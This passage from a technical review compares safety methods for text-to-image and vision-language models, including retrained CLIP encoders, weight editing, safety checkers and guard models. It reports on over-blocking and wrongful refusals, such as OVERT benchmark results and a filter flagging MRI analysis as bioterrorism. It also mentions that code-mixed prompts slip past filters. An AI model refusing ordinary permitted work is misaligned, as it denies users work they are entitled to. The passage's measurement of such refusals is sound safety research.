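SAGE recovers 3.8 of the 4.7 TIFA points that DES loses, without increasing nudity on these prompts. On the long prompts from DPG-Bench, it scores 53.0 and recovers 8.5 of the 11.6 points that DES loses.

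These results strengthen the case that semantic collapse causes the loss of detail. Adding only the spread loss to DES raised TIFA to 74.5, and adding only the neighbour loss raised it to 76.0, slightly more than using both. But both losses also keep the encoder closer to its original state. Giving more weight to DES's existing preservation loss might recover some of the same accuracy, but Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues don't report that comparison. Neighbour overlap rose only from 0.52 to 0.63, so many prompts still change neighbours without much harm to the pictures.

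The near-complete recovery also applies only to a model trained against sexual content. When the team extended the training to violence and illegal activity, SAGE had a CLIPScore of 24.9, barely above DES's 24.7 and well below the unmodified model's 26.5. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, SAGE scored 75.7 on TIFA, 3.4 points below the unmodified model. Like DES, SAGE does not help LLaVA.

### Editing weights instead of training

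D’Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, asked whether a CLIP encoder could become safer without any fine-tuning. Their method, UWM, looks for weights that matter more for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. It runs 400 ViSU quadruplets for each of the twenty kinds of harm through the encoders and scores each weight by how much signal passes through the units it connects. For the weight $\theta_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$, with $z_i$ the activation of unit $i$, the score is

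$$\phi_{ij}=\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i'}\lVert z_{i'}\rVert\,|\theta_{i'j}|\Bigr)\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j'}\lVert z_i\rVert\,|\theta_{ij'}|\Bigr),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of input and output units. The first factor measures the signal arriving at unit $j$, and the second the signal leaving unit $i$. After averaging, with less weight for units whose activation varies a lot, UWM divides the score for unsafe inputs by the score for safe ones. It then selects the top weights that make up 2% of a layer's total score.

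UWM reverses the sign of these weights, whereas pruning would set them to zero. The supplement to *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation* reports that as the multiplier on the weights goes from 1 through 0 (pruning) to −1 (UWM), the encoder gradually becomes safer and its retrieval gets worse. The choice of layer matters even more. Editing either of the text encoder's feed-forward layers reduced harmless image-to-caption retrieval from 39.8% to about 3% or less, so UWM edits the output layer of the text encoder's attention blocks instead. Nearly all of the safety gain came from the text encoder.

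D'Incà and colleagues also changed how they measure safety. Finding the right safe image requires both safety and accurate retrieval, so they check only whether a query is closer to the safe or the unsafe option within one ViSU quadruplet. The table gives the percentage of queries closer to the safe option, along with zero-shot accuracy averaged over 17 datasets.

| Measure | Original CLIP | UWM | Safe-CLIP |
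|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 72.7 | 61.3 | 54.2 |
| Unsafe caption closer to safe image | 5.2 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| Unsafe image closer to safe caption | 7.6 | 20.5 | 34.1 |
| Safe caption closer to safe image | 73.1 | 71.2 | 50.1 |
| Safe image closer to safe caption | 87.4 | 91.4 | 81.5 |

The fourth row shows that Safe-CLIP makes harmless searches less safe when the collection contains unsafe images, as expected from the target condition. Safe-CLIP ranks the safe image above the unsafe one 50.1% of the time, which is no better than chance, compared with 73.1% for the original CLIP.

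UWM largely avoids this problem and keeps more accuracy, but it is much less effective on unsafe queries. An unsafe caption is still closer to the unsafe image 88% of the time. In LLaVA, UWM also loses its advantage on ordinary tasks. On unsafe ViSU images, it reduced the share of unsafe descriptions from 31.7% to 21.9%, while Safe-CLIP reduced it to 8.0% and matched reference captions slightly better. Applying UWM on top of Safe-CLIP reduced the share to 3.5%, so UWM may be more useful as an addition to retraining than as a replacement.

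### HySAC: a curved embedding space

HySAC, a 2025 method from a team that includes three of ShieldCLIP's developers, places embeddings in hyperbolic space, whereas CLIP compares them by their angle in ordinary flat space. Hyperbolic space has much more room far from the centre. A circle of radius $r = 5$ has a circumference of about 31 in flat space ($2\pi r$) and about 466 in the standard hyperbolic plane ($2\pi\sinh r$).

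Hyperbolic space suits hierarchies because it grows fast enough to keep a tree's branches apart as they multiply at every level, while a flat space soon becomes crowded. Poppi and colleagues describe HySAC as arranging safe and unsafe content in such a hierarchy, where a search can move an unsafe query towards a safe region. Safe and unsafe versions of a scene can then stay related without sharing an embedding.

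HySAC's retrieval results are mixed. Poppi and colleagues found that when unsafe ViSUv2 captions were used to search for images, the first image was unsafe 32.1% of the time with HySAC, 62.9% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. When unsafe ViSUv2 images were used to search for captions, HySAC's rate was 79.4%, worse than Safe-CLIP's 71.2%. With real photographs from SMID as queries, the rate was 2.1% for HySAC and 34.5% for Safe-CLIP.

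HySAC also lacks the main advantage of a retrained encoder, which is that existing systems can adopt it without modification. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues say hyperbolic methods are currently incompatible with downstream applications, and the ShieldCLIP paper tests HySAC only on retrieval. Stable Diffusion's U-Net and LLaVA's projection matrix were fitted to CLIP's flat embeddings, so a developer would probably have to retrain them or add a trained converter. A search engine has no such component, so it could adopt HySAC by recomputing the embeddings of its collection and replacing cosine similarity with a hyperbolic measure.

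## Filters that inspect inputs and outputs

A filter leaves the encoder and the generator unchanged, so it avoids the damage that retraining does. Any output it lets through is exactly what the original model would have produced. Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a filter, for example, draws three giraffes as reliably as it does without one, as long as the filter accepts the prompt. The drawbacks are wrongly blocked requests, delay and extra computing, and their size depends partly on how the filter classifies content.

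### Fixed concepts and body parts

The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion is an output filter based on CLIP. Once a picture is finished, the checker computes its CLIP image embedding $v$ and compares it with stored text embeddings $c_i$, each representing an unwanted concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept $i$,

$$\cos(v,c_i)>\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is a threshold that the developers set by hand for that concept. A version of the checker in Bumblebee, a library of machine-learning models, has 17 unsafe concepts and 3 "sensitive" ones. A match with a sensitive concept doesn't block a picture, but it makes the other 17 thresholds slightly stricter. According to CompVis, the concepts are hidden on purpose, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

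The checker has its own copy of CLIP's image encoder, so replacing Stable Diffusion's text encoder does not affect it. But the checker needs an image encoder that still separates harmful images from safe ones. Safe-CLIP's image encoder gives a photograph of a nude person the embedding of a photograph of a clothed one, so a checker that used it would probably miss much of what it is supposed to find.

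The checker also blocks harmless pictures. It censored a picture of dolphins that Boykis (2022) was generating for a blog post. Because the checker's concepts are hidden, a user can't tell which one the dolphins resembled. Schramowski and colleagues decided not to use the checker in their safety guidance experiments because of its high false positive rate, though they considered it suitable for warning users.

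They used Q16 and NudeNet instead. Q16 also uses CLIP's image embeddings, but it learns its reference points from data. Its developers trained two embeddings, one for inappropriate content and one for everything else, on human-rated photographs from the SMID collection. Q16 assigns each picture to whichever embedding is closer.

NudeNet is an object detector that draws boxes around exposed parts of the body and gives each box a label from a fixed list. Researchers choose which labels to count. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *REVISION*, also counted female breasts, buttocks and the anus, while Ahn and Jung's totals for DES included feet, bellies and armpits. Two papers that report "nudity according to NudeNet" may therefore be measuring different things.

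### Guard models that read a policy

Some newer filters, called guard models, can be given a new rule in words, unlike the safety checker, Q16 and NudeNet. They are language models, often with an image encoder attached, that developers have trained to judge content. One example is LlavaGuard, which ShieldCLIP used as a second judge.

Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, is a recent example with 3 billion parameters. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe an input with three parts. An instruction gives the context and says how strict to be, a yes-or-no question names the harm ("Does this content promote violence?"), and the third part is the text or image to judge. The model computes a number, called a logit, for each word that could come next. The filter uses only the logits for "yes" and "no", and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

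$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}}.$$

If the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", the score is 0.73, and if it is 2.2 higher, the score is 0.90. The standard threshold is 0.5, so the filter flags content whenever "yes" is more likely than "no".

Training has to teach the model to answer the specific question, because a model that only detects unpleasant content would output "yes" for every question about a violent picture. Calvi and colleagues therefore paired the same content with different questions. A text about an arson attack might appear once with a question about physical violence, where the right answer is "yes", and once with a question about a related harm that isn't in the text, where it is "no". Unsafe images are harder to collect than text, so the team varied the questions about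 images, using about 2,000 phrasings. Images still make up only 4.5 million of the 54.1 million training examples.

An operator can make Shieldstral stricter by rewording the instruction, which changes the score, or by lowering the threshold, which changes what happens at a given score. Google's ShieldGemma 2, which has 4 billion parameters and accepts only images, allows both changes because it returns a score and lets operators change the policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and accepts images and text, returns a label instead of a score, and Calvi and colleagues class it as not designed for policies that change during use.

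OpenAI's free moderation model scores content in 13 fixed categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists only six that accept images, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence. The categories for hate, harassment and illicit acts accept only text, so developers need another tool to detect hateful images that contain no words.

Researchers usually compare guard models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter flags. Shieldstral has an average F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, compared with 71.6% for LlavaGuard, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. However, F1 depends on how common unsafe items are in the test, and they are usually much rarer in a real service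 than in a benchmark.

### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a service receives one million requests, 1% of them unsafe, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

There are 10,000 unsafe requests, so the filter catches 9,500 and misses 500. Of the 990,000 benign requests, it blocks 2%, or 19,800. It therefore blocks 29,300 requests in all, and only 32% of them are unsafe. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is unsafe, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate,

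$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The same filter would have a precision of 84% if 10% of requests were unsafe and 98% if half were. Its F1 score would be 96% on a benchmark where half the examples are unsafe, but 48% in the service.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The next table adds a looser and a stricter setting to the example, again with invented rates.

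| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe requests missed | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 85% | 0.5% | 1,500 | 4,950 | 63% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 100 | 49,500 | 17% |

Going from loose to medium catches 1,000 more unsafe requests and blocks 14,850 more benign ones, or about 15 for each extra catch. Going from medium to strict catches only 400 more and blocks another 29,700, or about 74 for each. The ratio typically rises like this because the unsafe requests that a filter still misses are the ones that look most like harmless requests. Of the three settings, medium is best if the operator considers one miss as bad as 50 wrongful blocks, and strict is best if the operator considers it as bad as 100.

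OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for realistic people in uploaded images and decides whether they are adults or children. At launch, the system did not allow edits to realistic images of children, and OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as "child". In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the realistic children but correctly labelled only 78% of the realistic adults. One in five of the images it labelled as realistic children showed something else. This share would be higher in a service where most uploaded photographs show adults, because the test set had more children than adults.

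### What OpenAI's filters catch

The same addendum reports tests of the whole safety system around GPT-4o's image generator, which OpenAI launched in March 2025. An input filter checked the prompt and any uploaded image, and an output filter checked the finished picture. The chat model that passes requests to the generator could also refuse them itself. OpenAI tested the two filters without the chat model's refusals and then with them. The table gives the percentage of cases without a policy violation in the output, and the percentage of permitted requests that the system did not refuse.

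| Test data | Safeguards | No violation | Permitted request not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trying to break the safeguards | Filters | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| | Filters and refusals | 97.1 | 85.6 |
| Automated attempts to break them | Filters | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| | Filters and refusals | 97.5 | 83.0 |
| Prompts modelled on real use | Filters | 92.9 | 99.6 |
| | Filters and refusals | 93.2 | 99.3 |

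In the first test, adding refusals reduced violations from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, violations fell and wrongful refusals rose by only 0.3 points each. The permitted requests in the first two tests were probably much closer to the limits of the policy, where an extra safeguard makes most of its mistakes. A small average rise in wrongful refusals can therefore mean a large rise for people whose ordinary work is near those limits. OpenAI doesn't report results for the generator with no safeguards, so the figures don't show how much the filters contributed.

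A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) evaluated each safety layer separately. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had the model generate them. An automatic grader decided which images broke the policy, using the consensus of ten judgments, and OpenAI then checked which of those images each layer would have caught. The model's "thinking" mode reasons about the request before generating an image.

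| Measure | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode broke the policy much less often than instant mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe one. But the filters caught a smaller share of the violations that remained, probably because the model had already dealt with the blatant requests, which are the easiest to filter. The two effects nearly cancelled out: 0.9% of all pictures generated in instant mode broke the policy and got past both layers, compared with 0.8% in thinking mode.

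The prompt layer and the image layer mostly miss different pictures. In instant mode, both would miss $12.7\%\times22.8\%=2.9\%$ of the violations if their misses were independent, and the actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the corresponding figures are 12.0% and 12.5%. A second filter is therefore nearly as useful as it would be if its errors were independent of the first one's. But two filters that each wrongly block 2% of benign requests will together block up to 4%.

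OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, breaks results down by kind of harm but not by layer. The table shows the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in that release. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that every blocked attempt would have produced an unsafe picture.

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
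|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

For sexual prompts, the safeguards block almost nine in ten attempts, and very little gets through. For prompts about wrongdoing, the model usually draws something safe, but the safeguards miss more than a fifth of the unsafe images it does produce. This could be because nudity is visible in the picture, whereas a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram.

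On the same prompts, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture 1.64% of the time, compared with 1.09% for Sunburst and 1.41% for Flare, the other model in the release. Neither model's difference from Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The 1.64% is almost twice the rate that the earlier card implies for Images 2.0, so the two cards' tests clearly differ and their figures should not be combined.

Neither card gives the rate at which the system blocks permitted requests, and at OpenAI's scale even a very low rate would affect many people. When the company launched Images 2.6 in November 2026, users were creating about 4 billion images a week, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version. At that volume, a filter that blocked one permitted image in a thousand would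 block about 4 million a week.

### Benchmarks for over-blocking

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures wrongful refusals directly, using 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

To build OVERT, the team started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For violence and discrimination, where those questions were too mild, Gemini wrote prompts from scratch. It also removed prompts that had become harmful. People who checked a sample of the remaining prompts judged more than 92% in every category harmless. Finally, the team ran each prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often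 enough. Refusal rates for ordinary requests would be much lower than OVERT's, because the team selected prompts that models were likely to refuse.

Cheng and colleagues tested four image generators on 1,800 of these prompts and on 1,785 harmful ones. They used DALL-E 3 through both its API and the ChatGPT website. On prompts about individuals' privacy, the API refused 7.5% and the website refused 88.0%. Since both used the same generator, most of the website's over-blocking must come from the system around the generator.

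Some of these refusals may have been deliberate. According to OpenAI's addendum, its DALL-E models had safeguards intended to prevent any picture of a public figure, and DALL-E 3 on the website refused 91.0% of OVERT's prompts about public figures' privacy. OVERT counts those refusals as errors, but many may have been correct under OpenAI's policy at the time. OpenAI relaxed the rule on adult public figures with GPT-4o. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes this launch as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach.

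Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Cheng and colleagues see this as a fundamental trade-off between safety and usefulness. However, a refusal counts as a safe response, so any system that refuses more of everything scores higher on both measures, which makes the correlation weaker evidence for such a trade-off. A more accurate filter could improve safety or usefulness without hurting the other. The team also tried rewriting the prompts, which reduced refusals but often changed what the user had asked for.

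Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image safety checker refused almost nothing in OVERT, although Schramowski and colleagues had avoided Stable Diffusion's own checker because of its false positives. The type of test could explain the difference. OVERT's prompts use alarming words to ask for harmless pictures, and an output filter checks only the pictures. With dolphins, the prompt is innocent but something in the picture sets off the filter.

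The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that OpenAI planned to retire DALL-E 3 in May 2026, so OVERT is already dated. But over-blocking remains a problem in newer systems, including some that don't generate images. The filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent 8% to 9% of tasks to a weaker model, according to an analysis quoted by The Decoder. A medical physicist, whose work often involves the word "nuclear", called the model unusable, and other users said it flagged the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism.

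### Editing the picture instead of blocking it

An output filter can also repair an image. ReVision, a method by Singh and colleagues, replaces only the parts that break the policy and works with any image generator.

A vision-language model takes the picture and a written policy as input. For each violation, it returns a label, a description of what is there, a description of a safe replacement, the words that should change, and a box around the relevant part of the picture. An existing editing tool, LOCATEdit, then redraws that part. LOCATEdit runs on a separate image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and uses that model's attention to match those words to areas of the picture, which gives a mask $M$ of the areas it may change.

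The mask can spread to similar objects. In one example, LOCATEdit was supposed to put clothes on a naked woman, but it also altered the clothed man next to her. ReVision therefore allows changes only where the mask overlaps the box, $G$:

$$M'=M\wedge G.$$

In pictures with several people or objects, this method reduced the visual change outside the boxes from 0.166 to 0.058 on LPIPS. Much of that improvement is guaranteed, since the method forbids edits outside the boxes. The measure also does not count damage to harmless things inside them.

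Singh and colleagues tested ReVision on 800 generated pictures showing nudity, weapons, smoking or alcohol, public figures or copyrighted characters. NudeNet found no nudity in any edited picture. Thirty-five students looked at 18 original and 18 edited pictures. They recognised the forbidden content in 96% of judgments on the originals and 15% on the edited ones, or 10% if vague answers such as "superhero" don't count. ReVision worked least well on smoking pictures, which were hardly any closer to the safe description after editing, as measured by CLIP similarity.

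These results depend on the detector finding the problem first. It flagged the right category in 88.4% of the pictures, but only 59.3% for nudity and 60.4% for smoking and alcohol. Some of the apparent misses for nudity may have been correct, because many of the pictures meant to show naked men showed someone clothed or only partly undressed. But an unsafe picture that the detector misses reaches the user unedited, just as it would with a filter that blocks.

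Editing therefore mainly changes what happens after detection. It tries to keep the harmless part of a request, as Safe-CLIP does, so the user gets a picture of two people instead of a black square. Unlike Safe-CLIP, it leaves a picture unchanged if the detector finds nothing wrong. A false positive alters a picture that needed no change, which may annoy the user less than a refusal but is also easier to overlook.

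### Delay and computing

A filter has to examine every request, including the great majority that are harmless, and this takes extra computation. A retrained encoder adds no computation per request because it is the same size as the one it replaces.

The delay depends mostly on the type of filter. In ReVision, detection with Gemini 3.5 Flash over the internet took a median of 7.2 seconds per picture. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took 1.6 seconds on the team's own hardware but was less accurate overall. Editing then added one to two seconds for each thing changed. OpenAI says the faster Images 2.6 model can produce a picture in as little as six seconds, so a seven-second check would more than double the wait.

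Shieldstral answers with a single word, so it needs only one pass through a small model. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI guard model for text, writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes much longer.

An input filter offsets some of the computation it uses, because the generator never runs on the requests it blocks. An output filter can act only after the model has generated the picture. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt layer would have stopped 77.2% of the violating pictures before the model generated them. The service would have had to generate the other 22.8% before it could catch them.

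## How well filters carry over to new images, harms and policies

A filter can't damage the model it protects, but it has to generalise too. A classifier that works on the images its developers collected may fail on a new kind of image, on a harm they didn't consider, or under another operator's rules.

### From photographs to generated images

Several of the filters used on image generators were trained on photographs. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They searched a web collection and the Lexica gallery for images of eleven kinds of harm listed in OpenAI's DALL-E policy, and three team members labelled the results by hand. After they removed the unclear images, about 10,100 remained, half from the web and half generated, and 40% of them were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers they tested.

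| Classifier | Harm | Real-world images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | sexual | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| NudeNet | sexual | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MultiHeaded | sexual | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| Q16 | violence | 69.3 | 61.2 |
| Q16 | hate | 64.1 | 33.6 |
| Q16 | shocking | 63.0 | 83.6 |

NudeNet and Q16 were trained on photographs, and MultiHeaded only on generated images. In most of these rows, each does better on the kind of image it was trained on, but Q16 scores higher on generated images for shocking content. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the image source, because F1 also depends on how common unsafe images are, and they make up 44% of the generated half and 36% of the other half.

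A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of style. Qu and colleagues took unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised and either restyled them as oil paintings, at six strengths, or tiled them into grids, a common layout on Lexica. They discarded versions whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 variations. NudeNet, Q16 and a third classifier generally missed the harm more often as the style became stronger or the grid larger. The scores could only fall, because the experiment started with photographs the classifiers got right, but the steady decline suggests that style itself matters.

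These results also affect the evidence on retrained encoders, because most of the harmful rates for those encoders were measured with Q16 and NudeNet together. The combination had an F1 of only 66.5% on the harms the two cover. Comparisons between encoders scored the same way may still hold, but the absolute rates are rough.

Newer filters do better, though their lead can depend on the test. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a guard model and two datasets. VisionHarm-T consists of web images, some of which were used for training. VisionHarm-C is a separate test set of 2,863 images, 77% of them generated.

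| Accuracy (%) | VisionHarm-T | VisionHarm-C | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | 92.0 | 91.3 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| LlavaGuard | 72.7 | 54.5 | 61.6 |

SafeVision scores almost as well on the second dataset as on the first, while LlavaGuard scores 18 points lower. The two datasets differ in their categories as well as their images, so the generated pictures may not be the cause of LlavaGuard's drop. On UnsafeBench, which another team made, SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 15.5 points to about one.

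### Newer generators

Image generators change faster than many filters. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and five multimodal language models that can draw, such as Janus Pro. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 pictures as safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the pictures, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier (called MultiHeaded above) on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

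With 400 pictures, the margin of error is at most five points either way, so the ranking is secure. The reason for the low scores is less clear. The prompts included violent, disturbing, hateful and political content as well as sexual content, but the Stable Diffusion checker covers only sexual content, so Qu and colleagues could test it only on those images. Its 59.0% is probably due as much to the missing categories as to unfamiliar pictures. Leng and colleagues also had no matching sample from older generators, so the figures don't show how far any of the three has declined.

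Newer generators also produce more unsafe images for filters to catch. The older Stable Diffusion 3.5 often fails on complicated or slangy prompts. On 50 unsafe prompts taken from 4chan posts, its standard version produced garbled images 80.0% of the time and its faster "Turbo" version 66.0%, while none of the language models did so more than 4.5% of the time. Given Chinese translations of a set of detailed unsafe prompts, both versions produced no unsafe images because they couldn't follow the language, while 19.7% of Janus Pro's images were unsafe. A filter may therefore have seemed adequate with Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the model often failed to produce the unsafe images requested.

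The team also ran each generator's pictures through a filter for explicit images and used the Moderation API to judge those that passed. For one set of prompts, the unsafe share of pictures from Bagel, another of the language models, fell only from 47.3% to 26.7%.

### Other cultures and languages

People in different places also disagree about which pictures are harmful. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. After workshops on AI safety, students wrote prompts that drew on local life, looked at pictures from several image generators, and submitted those they considered harmful. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures.

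The team ran the pictures through ShieldGemma 2 with its default policy, which covers violence, sexually explicit images and dangerous content. The model classified 55.5% of the pictures as safe.

| Harm named by the participant | Passed as safe (%) |
|---|---|
| Violent or graphic imagery | 48.8 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0 |
| Other | 51.2 |
| Hate and harassment | 55.9 |
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85.5 |

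A missing category could explain why the filter passed half of the stereotypes, but not why it passed most of the sexual images, which its policy covers. The students may have had a stricter idea of what counts as explicit, or the filter may have missed the content. Oddly, the filter flagged the other half of the stereotypes, though it wasn't checking for them. Some of these catches may be accidental, since its categories often didn't match the students'. The dataset has no harmless pictures, so it can't show how many false alarms ShieldGemma 2 would raise in the same places.

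Some of the harms depend on knowledge that a general policy is unlikely to contain, so a filter could describe a picture correctly and still fail to block it. Students in India submitted pictures of the national flag used as a couch cover and of a Hindu man eating beef in front of the god Ganesh. In Nigeria, some students flagged a close-up of a cat's eye because of an association between cats and witchcraft.

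The language of a prompt also affects whether an input filter catches it. Many prompts in PLACES mix English with a local language, as people in these regions do in everyday speech. Rastogi and colleagues translated the mixed prompts fully into English and ran both versions through ShieldGemma's text filter. The filter passed 39% of the mixed prompts whose English versions it flagged. For example, it flagged "a man serving raw pork in a mosque" but not the same prompt with "masjid" in place of "mosque".

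The team concludes that mixing languages lets prompts get around filters. However, other prompts were flagged only in the mixed version, so the overall share flagged fell only from 5.5% in English to 4.9% in the mixed version. With Perspective API, a toxicity filter, it fell from 20.9% to 20.6%. The filters are inconsistent across languages, but these figures don't show that they are much more lenient with mixed prompts.

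### Pictures that are harmful because of their use

A forged bank record or a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure can cause harm without showing nudity or blood. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "functional visual harm" for harm that comes from what a picture enables rather than what it depicts. One of their examples is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives children unsafe advice about medicines. They wrote 669 requests for functionally harmful pictures, and the 11 image generators they tested refused an average of only 2.45%.

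They then tested five guard models on 500 of the resulting pictures, all confirmed as harmful by people, and on 200 harmless pictures of the same types, such as diagrams and records.

| Guard model, given only the picture | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageGuard | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Shieldstral | 44.0 | 0.0 |

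ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures equally often, so it provided no protection here. Shieldstral, the best of the five filters, still missed more than half of the harmful pictures. The zeros in the last column are less precise than they look, because a filter that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless pictures would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200.

General-purpose models did better than the guard models. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a general safety policy covering the benchmark's ten areas of risk, and it caught 49.8% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6%. Both models could therefore recognise many of these harms without special training as filters.

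### Harm that comes from an image and a text together

A post can also be harmful when neither its picture nor its text is. The following invented example combines two photographs with two captions.

| | "Give your child a cup of this every morning" | "Keep this out of your child's reach" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of apple juice | harmless | harmless |
| Photograph of bleach | harmful | harmless |

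Suppose a harmful post pairs a photograph of bleach with a caption about a morning cup. One filter checks the photograph, another checks the caption, and the service blocks the post if either filter flags it. The photograph filter can stop this post only by flagging every photograph of bleach, which would also block a useful warning. The caption filter can stop it only by flagging the caption, which would also block a post about apple juice. Making each filter more accurate doesn't help, because only the combination of photograph and caption distinguishes the harmful post from the others.

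Retraining a CLIP encoder has the same limit. CLIP encodes the photograph and the caption separately, so neither encoder can adjust its embedding based on the other's input.

The closest recent measurement comes from FVH-Bench. When Zhu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 the prompt along with the generated picture, its recall rose from 14.6% to 43.0%, with no false positives in either case. The gain may not come from combining the two, because some of the prompts may reveal the harmful purpose by themselves and the comparison did not include the prompt alone.

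A filter that accepts both images and text also needs training examples in which the harm depends on both. In *Shieldstral*'s training data, an image with text is labelled "unsafe" if either part is unsafe. By that rule, the bleach photograph with the morning-cup caption counts as safe, because neither part is unsafe alone. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a newer guard model, explicitly includes risks that arise from combining image and text.

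### New policies

Guard models that read a policy should be able to enforce rules that were not in their training data. Calvi and colleagues tested this for Shieldstral with a second set of categories, designed separately from the training set. The second set has 52 narrow categories in 12 broad classes. No narrow category exactly matches a training category, but 10 of the 12 classes have a rough counterpart in the training set.

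For each category, a language model wrote one text that contained the harm and another that contained a related harm instead. The filter had to answer the same question about both. For example, when asked "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?", it should answer "yes" for a text about an assault and "no" for one about a kidnapping. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the larger and slower GPT-OSS-Safeguard.

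On a validation set built in a similar way to the test set, the untrained model always answered "no" and was right for 37.8% of the texts, so the correct answer for the other 62.2% was "yes". A filter that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of about 77% on that set. Training only on public safety data gave a lower score, 61.1%, and adding the texts written to teach fine distinctions raised it to 84.4%. Shieldstral does seem to have learned to tell new rules apart, but its 91.3% is a smaller improvement than it sounds over a filter that always answers "yes". The test also contains no images.

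Work on images is less encouraging. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces an image benchmark with 2,000 test cases and 28 policies. Existing guard models proved brittle on it when the policy changed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that UnsafeBench and similar tests use one fixed policy, so a good score on them doesn't show that a filter can follow a different policy.

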